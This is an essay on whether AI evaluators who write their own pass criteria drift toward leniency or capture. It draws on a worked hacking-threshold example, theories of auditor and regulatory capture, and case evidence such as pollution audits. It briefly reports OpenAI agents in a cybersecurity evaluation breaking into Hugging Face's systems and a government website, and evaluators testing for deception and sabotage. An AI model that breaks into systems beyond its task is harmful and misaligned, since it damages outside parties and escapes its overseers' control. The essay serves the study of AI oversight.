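# Independence of AI evaluators who define their own pass criteria

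## Who tests frontier AI and who decides what counts as a pass

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Before a company releases such a system, people test what it can do and how it behaves, and an evaluator, inside or outside the company, judges from the results whether it is safe enough. In older fields of safety testing, evaluators often work from someone else's standard. AI has few such standards, so its evaluators often write their own or fill in the parts that the drafters left vague. This raises the questions of whether such evaluators come to favour the companies they oversee over time, and which arrangements make that less likely.

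Companies set most of the rules now in use. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a company's rules, or a law, require further action, such as stronger safeguards or a delay. A company states its thresholds in a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published policy that also sets out what the company will do when a model reaches one. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, these frameworks typically work in two stages. Company staff first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, for example by giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

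Some developers also write a risk report, in which they argue that the risk from their models is at a stated level. The pass criterion is the full rule for turning evidence into a verdict: the threshold, the tests, the scoring and the burden of proof. Two evaluators with identically worded thresholds can therefore still apply very different pass criteria.

Several kinds of body do this work.

- Company test teams run most of the tests, and they know the model best.
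- Internal review boards are committees or officers, inside the company or on its board of directors, that advise on or decide whether the framework's conditions are met. The Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI's foundation is one.
- Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test models or review a company's evidence. METR, a nonprofit, studies how much AI systems can do on their own and what risks follow; Apollo Research looks for deception, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists "strategic deception, in-context scheming, and sabotage" among the things it assessed in OpenAI's GPT-5.6.
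- Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models for the state, often before release and by agreement with the developer.
- Licensed verifiers, or independent verification organizations, would be private evaluators that a government designates or licenses to assess developers. Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed legislation to create them.

### One test, from the written rule to the release

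Suppose a company's safety framework bars it from releasing any model that can "carry out a complete attack on a well-defended corporate network without expert help" unless strong safeguards are in place. People use discretion at eight or more points when they apply this rule to a new model and decide whether to release it.

1. **The wording.** The drafters chose "complete", "well-defended" and "expert help", and defined none of them. A network with up-to-date software and nobody watching it at night may or may not count as well defended.

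2. **The tasks.** The test team cannot attack a real company, so it picks 40 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. The choice matters a great deal. AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old, records that performance varied greatly from one area of hacking to another, so that a low score in one does not settle the others. The Frontier Model Forum raises a further doubt, that such exercises may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at attacks.

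3. **The effort.** Evaluators call the work of drawing out what a model can do elicitation. With a plain prompt and a command line, the model solves 9 of the 40 tasks. Engineers then spend two weeks on better prompts and software tools, and get round the model's refusals, and it solves 17. The team decides when to stop. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

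4. **The scoring.** A computer can check whether the model found the hidden text, but a person decides how many attempts it gets. Take a task that the model solves one time in ten. On a single attempt it will probably fail. On ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and that is the figure of interest if a real attacker can keep trying. Open-ended tasks need a marking scheme as well, and somebody has to write it.

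5. **The comparison with the threshold.** The team allows one attempt per task and reports 17 out of 40, or 42.5%. The framework contains no number to set this against. After seeing the score, the head of testing proposes that solving half of the tasks would count as reaching the threshold. The AI Security Institute's stated goal was the reverse order, to define in advance which results would lie above a threshold.

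6. **The judgement "ruled out".** Even if the 40 tasks are a fair sample of the attacks that matter, chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 27% to 58% around the score, and the 50% line falls inside it. If the company must hold a model back only when the evidence shows the dangerous ability, the model passes. If the company may release it only when the evidence rules the ability out, the same score is a fail. The framework's drafters never chose between the two, and a senior researcher writes that the threshold is "ruled out".

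7. **The release decision.** A committee of executives reads a two-page summary and approves the release. It could have asked for more testing, or limited the model to selected customers.

8. **The exception.** A month later a customer connects the model to better tools, and it solves 23 of the tasks. Under the framework the company should now withdraw it. The chief executive grants a 30-day exception while engineers build filters.

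Each of these choices has a respectable reason behind it and requires no dishonesty, but each could have gone the other way. Time pressure also affects them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such tests, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. An evaluator with four days will do less elicitation than one with 20, so a low score may reflect the lack of time more than the model's capabilities.

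### Five powers

The eight choices come down to five powers, which different people can hold.

- *Writing the criterion* means fixing the threshold, the tests, the scoring and the burden of proof before a case arises.
- *Interpreting it* means saying what its words amount to in the case at hand, for instance whether 40 puzzles can stand for a well-defended network.
- *Measuring* means producing the evidence, including the decision to stop looking for more.
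- *Deciding* means issuing the verdict.
- *Enforcing or excusing* means making the developer bear the consequence of the verdict, or letting it off.

When the drafters of a pass criterion leave a gap, whoever interprets the criterion gets the power to fill it. The invented company's head of testing, whose job was to measure, ended up writing the most important number in the criterion. The names on the policy are therefore not enough to show who controls a pass. The table shows who usually holds each power in four arrangements. Real cases vary, especially for licensed verifiers, where the details depend on the law (California's SB 813 was one proposal).

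| Power | Company framework | Outside review of a company's risk report | Licensed-verifier scheme | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Company | Company; the reviewer can suggest changes | Government sets aims; verifier may write the detail | Legislature and regulator |
| Interpreting | Test team and internal review board | Company, then the reviewer in its critique | Verifier | Regulator, with appeal to courts |
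| Measuring | Test team, sometimes with outside help | Mostly the company; the reviewer checks | Verifier, using company access | Regulator, or company under its rules |
| Deciding | Company leadership or its board | Company; the reviewer gives an opinion | Verifier | Regulator |
| Enforcing or excusing | Company leadership or its board | Company; the reviewer can publish | Government | Regulator and courts |

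An outside review of a risk report can be a serious check on a company's reasoning, but the company still decides whether to release the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, working from an unredacted copy. A separate METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, lists the non-public evidence behind it: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight".

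Outside evaluators have more power when they bring their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirmation, in which the outsider checks the developer's own assessment; robustness assessment, in which the outsider picks the methods; and supplementation, in which the outsider provides extra expertise or labour for the developer. OpenAI's description of its outside testing mostly fits the second category. The outside teams apply their own methods, and their findings add to the tests that the company runs under its Preparedness Framework.

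Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and define metrics and criteria themselves, because an auditor who can only validate the company's chosen approach will miss whatever that approach leaves out. The argument is strong, but such an auditor would interpret, measure and decide under its own criterion. Moving the work from the company to a private verifier or a public agency, as in the last two columns of the table, may therefore leave these powers just as concentrated as before.

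### Four kinds of independence, and competence

People who call an evaluator independent can mean different things. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements, and defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the post's other two requirements, sufficient access and freedom to publish. If financial and operational independence are counted separately, these requirements cover four kinds of independence (financial, operational, access and publication), plus competence.

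*Financial independence* means that the evaluator's income and assets do not depend on the verdict or on the company's goodwill. Non-cash benefits matter too. METR states in *Featured Research*, on its website, that it accepts no payment for its work with companies, though they do provide access and tokens (the units by which companies measure use of their models). NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this kind of benefit "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." The consulting firm Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, has a separate business relationship with the company to promote its tools to other firms.

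*Organisational independence* means that the company does not choose, manage or dismiss the people who judge it. An internal review board can have some organisational independence if its members answer to the directors and the product team cannot remove them. An outside evaluator can lack it. Experts told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that evaluators' independence was a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. Personal ties also affect organisational independence. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.

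*Informational independence* means that the evaluator can get the evidence it needs without the company deciding what it sees. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by level of assurance, based partly on this independence. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The highest level requires the auditor to be able to rule out material deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues think is not yet feasible.

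*Editorial independence* means that the evaluator controls its conclusions and can publish them. A company may have good reason to remove trade secrets or instructions for misuse from a report. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge the risk.

An evaluator can be independent in some of these four respects and not in others. In a current example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which the nonprofit research lab's staff would work inside the company for six weeks. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It has editorial control, though OpenAI can request redactions. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members and decides on any request for further access. So Transluce is close to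 independent financially, partly independent editorially, and much less independent in organisation and information. Calling the whole arrangement "independent" or "not independent" would hide these differences, and Transluce deserves credit for publishing terms detailed enough to show them.

An evaluator's competence is separate from its independence. An evaluator with no ties to anyone can still choose poor tasks, elicit badly, and issue a false pass, a verdict that a system meets the standard when it does not. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) conflates the two in discussing an outside investigation of a security breach by OpenAI's agents. The three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.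 The short visits affect informational independence. The weak tools limit competence, and a wholly independent team using them would have faced the same limit.

Independence and expertise can also conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. An evaluator that hires only people with no such history may end up with a team that cannot tell a good test from a bad one. Even the best staff are limited by the science, which the AI Security Institute thought too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe.

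### Drift, capture and justified revision

Evaluators have to change their criteria as models and test methods change, so a change alone is not evidence of wrongdoing. A revision is justified if a disinterested expert would make it on the same evidence. Drift is a gradual shift in criteria or verdicts that favors the overseen party and is not justified by better evidence. It can happen even when the written criteria stay the same, for example if evaluators take "well-defended" to mean a slightly stronger network each year. Capture is a settled state in which an overseer serves the overseen party instead of the public. Drift can lead to capture, but it can also stop or reverse long before that.

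Drift usually means a looser standard, but it can also mean a stricter one, which may suit an established company if its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

In practice the three can look identical. Suppose an outside evaluator gives the invented company's next model the same 40 hacking tasks, this time with the limit set beforehand at half. The model solves 22, or 55%, and fails. The evaluator then finds that the answers to 10 of the tasks, including 9 that the model solved, had leaked onto the internet, and removes those tasks. The model's score is now 13 out of 30, or 43%, and it passes.

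If leaks were unrelated to which tasks the model solved, there would be only about a 1% chance that nine or more of the ten removed tasks were ones it had solved. But leaks can explain this pattern, because a model most easily solves tasks whose answers it may have seen. A disinterested expert would probably have removed the same tasks, which would make the change a justified revision.

But the evaluator may have looked for faults only because a release was waiting, and only among the tasks the model had solved. Some of the 18 tasks it failed may be impossible for any model to solve, and removing those would push the score back up. Searching for faults this selectively would be drift, even if every removal was correct. Or the company may have supplied the list of faulty tasks, as it did for the previous three models, and the evaluator may have stopped checking such lists. That would begin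 to look like capture, although one verdict could never establish it, because capture is a settled state that can be seen only across many cases. The published score would be 43% in all three versions. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know who proposed the removals, when they were proposed, and whether anyone examined the failed tasks as carefully as the solved ones.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

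In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the breach, according to Mother Jones, and METR published their report in August. Further admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to stronger outside assessment and argued that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control"; Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them employee-level access. Later that month both companies, with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA, signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.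 Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October, according to Reuters's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the terms as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed with NPR about the access. When the companies signed the accord, NPR found no law that required third-party evaluations or set their extent, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended them.

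## Why an evaluator that writes its own criteria may become lenient

AI companies choose most of their outside evaluators, who, like the companies' own test teams, decide much of the pass criterion as they go. The argument for expecting their verdicts to become more lenient rests on three premises.

1. The evaluator depends on the company for something it wants to keep, such as fees, access or future jobs.
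2. The pass criterion leaves room for judgement.
3. If the evaluator uses that room leniently, outsiders will find it hard to prove the verdict wrong.

If all three hold, the argument goes, verdicts will shift in the company's favour.

Almost every evaluator depends to some degree on the company it evaluates. Members of an internal review board may be paid by the company, and an outside evaluator that refuses fees still needs access. Even a government agency can depend on fees from the firms it supervises. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how the US Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to court fee-paying savings banks with the promise of lax regulation. The effect of dependence on judgement is less certain. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reports that companies become more likely to switch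 auditors after a critical audit. But Moore and colleagues concede that the evidence on whether this power to hire and fire makes audits worse is only indirect.

Evaluating AI today plainly requires judgement. The hypothetical company with the hacking test had to make eight discretionary choices to get from its written rule to the release. Drafters can reduce this discretion by setting numbers in advance, but they cannot eliminate it while test methods change with each generation of models.

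Leniency is easy to prove when an evaluator passes a model at 60% despite a written limit of 50%, but much harder to prove when the evaluator chose an easy set of tasks. Kwak runs into this problem with the deregulation that preceded the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Even with hindsight, he does not think one can say categorically that the regulators acted against the public interest, because bad outcomes do not prove bad policy and plausible arguments supported the policy at the time. Safety verdicts are also hard to judge by outcomes, because luck may lead a model to cause harm after a reasonable pass or no harm after a false one.

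The three premises do not quite establish the conclusion. Evaluators who have room for judgement but no bias would err in both directions, and many of their errors would cancel out. Verdicts drift only if something makes dependent evaluators lenient. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have proposed several ways this can happen.

### Repeat business and shopping for a lenient evaluator

Economists have studied the commercial pressure in credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay and are usually paid by the issuer of the bond they rate. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this arrangement mathematically. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only a bad one can default. The agency announces its fee, then analyzes the investment and gets a signal of its quality that is right more often than not. It shows the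 proposed rating to the issuer, who pays only if it wants the rating published. The agency may therefore earn nothing from a truthful bad rating, but it can collect the fee by giving a false good one, though it loses some reputation later if the investment defaults.

A credit rating agency inflates a rating when the fee is worth more than the reputation it expects to lose. This happens more in booms, when more investors take ratings at face value and defaults are rarer, and with issuers who bring repeat business or large deals. Adding a second agency often makes the problem worse, because the issuer can approach both and buy only the better rating.

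Real rating agencies also used judgement, often adjusting the output of their credit models before settling on a rating. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang in which these adjustments tended to raise ratings.

Companies that shop among evaluators can get inflated verdicts even when every evaluator is honest. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this in 2009 with a model in which rating agencies always report truthfully, but their information is noisy and the issuer picks which report to publish. Suppose an AI model ought to fail, and each of three honest evaluators has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, a company that publishes only its best result has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of a false pass.

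Over several rounds, the company can also keep returning to whichever evaluator has the easiest tests. The typical verdict would then become more lenient even though no evaluator had changed its standards.

The analogy only partly applies to AI evaluators. Some take no fees, few organisations can do the work, and a company that names its assessors before they start cannot quietly drop one whose findings are unfavourable. But a company can decline to invite an evaluator back, and for a research organisation that depends on access to unreleased models, this may be as damaging as losing a fee.

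### When leniency pays

The trade-off between income now and reputation later fits in one line. Let F be the future income or access that an evaluator loses by failing a company's model. Let R be what it loses if someone exposes a false pass, and q the chance of exposure. For an evaluator that thinks only of its own interests, leniency pays when

F > qR.

Suppose a hypothetical evaluator has ten clients, each worth $2 million in future business. Failing one client costs it F = $2 million, and exposure as lenient would cost it R = $20 million if all ten left. If the probability of exposure, q, is 5%, the expected loss from leniency is $1 million, so leniency costs less than failing the client. If q is 15%, the expected loss is $3 million, so leniency costs more. The break-even probability is F/R, or 10%.

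An evaluator with few clients has a much stronger incentive to be lenient. With only two such clients, it would have R = $4 million, and leniency would pay at any chance of exposure below 50%. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so an evaluator that works only in that field cannot spread its income across many clients. Some accounting scholars have argued on similar grounds that large audit firms should resist pressure better than small ones, though Moore and colleagues find the research inconclusive. They also point out that the partner in charge of a client's account may need that client badly even if the firm does not. The partner's F and R differ from the firm's, so the partner may gain from leniency even when the firm would not.

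Writing its own criterion changes an evaluator's incentives mainly by lowering q, the chance that a false pass is exposed. For that to happen, something has to prompt an inquiry, and the inquiry has to show that the evaluator departed from the standard. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a false pass leads to an incident and then an inquiry. If somebody else wrote the criterion and put a number in it, the inquiry might have a 50% chance of showing a breach, which gives q = 30% × 50% = 15%. If the evaluator decided for itself what "well-defended" meant, the inquiry might have a one-in-six chance, and q falls to 5%. Even with the same clients, that drop is enough to make leniency serve the evaluator's interests better than rigour.

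An evaluator that also controls revisions can lower q further by changing the criterion after the verdict but before the inquiry, and describing the old reading as out of date.

The formula probably understates the temptation to be lenient, because the loss of a client is certain and immediate, while exposure is uncertain and may be years away. Moore and colleagues draw on research by Kahneman and Tversky, which found that people who face a sure loss often prefer to gamble on a larger one. At q = 12%, where the expected loss from leniency is $2.4 million, some evaluators would still be lenient.

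### Biased judgement without bad faith

An evaluator that compares F with qR knows that it is being lenient. Moore and colleagues think such deliberate leniency is the exception among people. In their theory of "moral seduction", professionals gradually give in to pressure while still believing that their judgement is sound.

People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. An evaluator that looks for leaked answers only among the tasks a model has solved may sincerely believe it is being thorough.

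People are also more willing to approve someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves. Moore and colleagues apply this to auditors, who judge accounts the client has prepared. It may apply equally to an evaluator reviewing a company's risk report, because the company has already proposed the answer and the evaluator only has to decide whether it is acceptable.

Earlier verdicts then influence later ones. Moore and colleagues describe a hypothetical auditor who allows a borderline accounting practice. The next year the client goes slightly over the line, and the auditor allows that too, because objecting would mean having to explain the first decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it. By the fourth year the auditor and client are working together to hide what they did earlier. Moore and colleagues offer this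 as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and they do not document each step. AI companies release models every few months, so an evaluator could go through the same sequence in little more than a year.

Laboratory work supports the underlying psychology. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched what they said in public, which suggests that they believed their biased assessments. Experiments of this kind cannot show how large the effect would be in a team of specialists with weeks to work and colleagues to check them.

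If the bias is sincere, an evaluator's assurances about its own integrity are weak evidence. An accountants' representative told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000 that his profession "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", and he may well have meant it. Penalties are also less effective than the formula implies, because a higher q deters only people who suspect their verdict is wrong.

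Moore, Tetlock and colleagues put more hope in requiring people to justify themselves promptly to expert colleagues whose views are hard to guess. They also describe how this failed at Andersen, which had an internal Professional Standards Group for this purpose. The firm's most senior people overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

### Dependence on the company for information

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Part of his explanation is that a few firms with a lot at stake follow a regulator closely, while millions of voters, each with little at stake, do not.

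*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1991) presents a formal model in which a legislature wants to regulate a firm but cannot see its true costs. An agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that costs are low. The agency can hide this proof by claiming to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof. The firm earns more if the legislature stays ignorant, so it has reason to share some of that gain with the agency in return for silence. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it finds, or by cutting the firm's profit from the agency's silence.

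An AI evaluator can hide proof of a dangerous ability by reporting that its tests were inconclusive. This helps the company only if those who want to hold the model back must prove that it has the ability. If the company must instead rule the ability out before release, an inconclusive report stops the release. The evaluator has the most room to be lenient when the criterion doesn't say who has the burden of proof, because it can then wait until it has seen the results to decide what "inconclusive" means for the release.

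Dependence on others for information can also weaken an evaluator that hides nothing. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who says that an agency acting in good faith may rely on information from the firms it regulates and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". Too much information can also make skeptical review difficult. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for interest groups that flood an agency with complex material it is legally required to consider. The three outsiders who investigated the security breach by OpenAI's agents had the same difficulty, which can arise without anyone intending it, and handed much of the analysis to AI agents.

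At the extreme, the overseer adopts the company's own measurements. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks use their internal models to calculate how much capital they had to hold, and the banks used the flexibility to borrow more. In exchange, the SEC gained new oversight powers, which it hardly used, according to Kwak.

### Shared background and beliefs

Kwak writes mainly about what he calls cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the public interest much as the industry does. He says this can happen when regulators trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, or listen to people in their social networks.

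The supporting experiments mostly involve small groups and games with money. Participants sorted into arbitrary groups gave more to members of their own group, and officer trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another experiment, people who had apparently done well in a trivia quiz received better offers in an unrelated bargaining game.

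Kwak argues that bank regulation had all the right conditions for regulators to become lenient. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so the regulators and lobbyists in a meeting were often the same kind of people at different points in their careers. When officials setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive mistook someone there for one of the visiting officials. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's existing regulator.

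AI evaluators and AI developers work in the same small labour market and often share training and friends. An evaluator who thinks of the developer's safety team as colleagues on the same mission may accept its explanation of an odd result more readily than they would a stranger's. The shared mission could also make the evaluator stricter, if the safety team privately wants outside support against its own management. Kwak's contrasting example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people with strong views on protecting the environment and which scholars often cite as an agency that industry has not captured.

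Cultural capture is the hardest of these mechanisms to test. Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it decided an outcome, because people could always have reached their beliefs for other reasons. Laboratory games played for small sums are also weak evidence about a decision on which a regulator has spent months. The possibility of cultural capture is a reason to vary the backgrounds of an evaluation team, but not grounds for accusing any particular team.

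### When one body interprets and enforces its own rules

American administrative law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because federal agencies often write, interpret and enforce the same rules. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that judges should accept an agency's reading of its own regulation unless the reading was plainly wrong. In *Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules* (1996), John Manning argued that judges should interpret regulations independently. A legislature has some reason to write precise statutes, he reasoned, because vague ones give power to somebody else, whereas an agency that writes a vague regulation keeps that power and can announce the meaning later, when it knows whom the meaning will affect.

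The Court came close to agreeing in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a veteran's dispute over disability benefits, but it limited the old doctrine instead of ending it. Judges must first try to resolve the text themselves and may defer only if it remains genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect its considered judgement, which excludes a position adopted for convenience in a lawsuit. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four of the nine justices, responded to Manning's claim about incentives that nobody had produced real evidence of agencies writing vague rules on purpose. She added that agencies have a reason to be clear because they want people to comply.

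Kwak illustrates the concern about lawsuits with a 1992 case in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the litigation, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest", which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. The dispute was about the meaning of a statute, and the Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). But the case shows how a body can decide what a standard means when it already knows who will benefit.

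It is not unlawful in itself for one body to both investigate a case and decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed a Wisconsin medical board to decide whether to suspend the licence of a doctor it had investigated. The Court presumed that officials are honest, and required anyone who objects to show that combining the two roles creates too great a risk of bias in the circumstances. It named a financial interest in the outcome as one circumstance in which the risk is too great.

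*Withrow* supports the view that it is sometimes acceptable for the same person to investigate and judge. A salaried official with no stake in the case can probably do both. An evaluator that interprets its own criterion and also needs the company's business is in a weaker position, and there is usually no court to review whether a private evaluator's interpretation was reasonable.

### Reputation, expertise and the standard of proof

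Defenders of dependent evaluators argue that the need for credibility can deter leniency, because a pass is worthless if everyone knows that the evaluator passes everything. Bolton and colleagues include this loss of credibility in their model. The deterrent works when the people who rely on the verdict can judge its quality. Large customers and insurers with their own experts might be able to, but most users of a chatbot take a pass at face value, as the trusting investors did. Changes in the law can also weaken the deterrent, as when the United States reduced accounting firms' liability in securities fraud cases in 1995.

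Expertise is a better argument for letting evaluators write criteria. People close to a system understand it best, and Moore, Tetlock and colleagues accept that removing every conflict of interest would cost far too much. The evaluator is also often the first to find that a test no longer works, and Brundage and colleagues' case for auditors with their own criteria still holds. The argument that evaluators may become lenient therefore depends on their having both discretion over the criteria and something to lose from a fail. Discretion is much less concerning when the evaluator loses nothing by failing a system.

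In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. They ask an accuser to give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted in ways that plausibly caused part of it.

Little evidence meets that standard. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a lawyer for the railroads, predicted that the new federal railroad commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that a prediction by an interested party does not show that the commission did so. They also criticise Stigler for inferring the purpose of a regulation from who benefited from it, since almost any regulation benefits someone.

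On this definition, a sincere evaluator that becomes lenient without any pressure from the company is not captured, although the public loses just as much. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some cases. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is common. If the same holds for AI evaluators, it would usually make sense to respond to some leniency by repairing the arrangement and keeping the evaluator.

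A dispute over auditing also concerned how much proof a reformer needs. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued for trusting the profession and gathering more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing carried the greater risk. Both positions make sense, but for different decisions. Carpenter and Moss's standard suits an accusation that a particular body serves the industry. Someone designing a new arrangement accuses nobody, so a plausible mechanism is enough to justify precautions that are easy to adopt. Burdensome precautions, such as excluding everyone with industry experience, need better evidence.

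### Drift toward severity

By the same reasoning, an evaluator can become severe instead of lenient. Some evaluators get grants, publicity or promotion for finding danger, and may gain little from a series of reassuring results. Such an evaluator benefits from severity when the gain from an alarming verdict exceeds the loss from being discredited multiplied by the chance of being discredited. If the gain is $1 million and the loss is $5 million, the evaluator benefits whenever that chance is below 20%.

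Unjustified severity is hard to detect because a wrongly failed model may never reach the public, so nobody learns that it was safe, whereas a false pass can end in a visible disaster. But the developer knows the model well and has every reason to challenge a fail, while the people a false pass puts at risk usually do not know that there was a verdict. Small developers, unlike large ones, often cannot afford a long technical dispute, so excessive severity may affect them most.

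Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that labour unions or activists who value safety more than the public does could also capture a regulator. Some critics say environmental groups have done this to the Environmental Protection Agency, though other scholars dispute it. Established firms can also benefit from strict rules. Large US textile firms stopped pressing for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could explain just as well why the limits survived.

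An evaluator may face pressure both from companies that control its access and from funders who want to hear about risks. These pressures don't necessarily balance, so the evaluator could be lenient towards the companies it works with every month and harsh towards developers it has never met. Its average verdict would still look moderate.

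## Evidence from pollution audits, credit ratings, research ethics boards and aircraft certification

AI evaluators have not been working long enough for anyone to know whether their verdicts are becoming more lenient. Other industries have relied for decades on evaluators who depend on the parties they evaluate, and researchers have caught some of them passing what they should have failed. Each case's relevance to AI depends on how much of the pass criterion the evaluator controlled. An inspector who compares a reading with a legal limit can only get the reading wrong, while a rating agency that writes its own model can also change what a result means. The table lists six fields in rough order of how much control the evaluator had.

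| Field | Who wrote the criterion | What the evaluator controlled | Who chose or paid the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution in Gujarat | Government, as numerical limits | Measurement | The factory |
| Vehicle emissions | Government, as numerical limits | Measurement | The vehicle's owner |
| Company accounts | Standard-setters, partly in general words | Measurement and interpretation | The company |
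| Aircraft | Government | Much of the measurement and interpretation | The manufacturer, as employer |
| Research ethics | Government, in general words | Interpretation and the decision | Often the trial's sponsor |
| Credit ratings | The rating agency | Model, standard and final adjustment | The issuer of the security |

### Factory pollution in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how some factories got their environmental auditors. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and reported air and water readings to the regulator. The scheme limited audit firms to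 three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random half, 233 plants, moved to a new arrangement with four parts.

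1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not themselves audit plants of this class, so they had no clients among them to protect.
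4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

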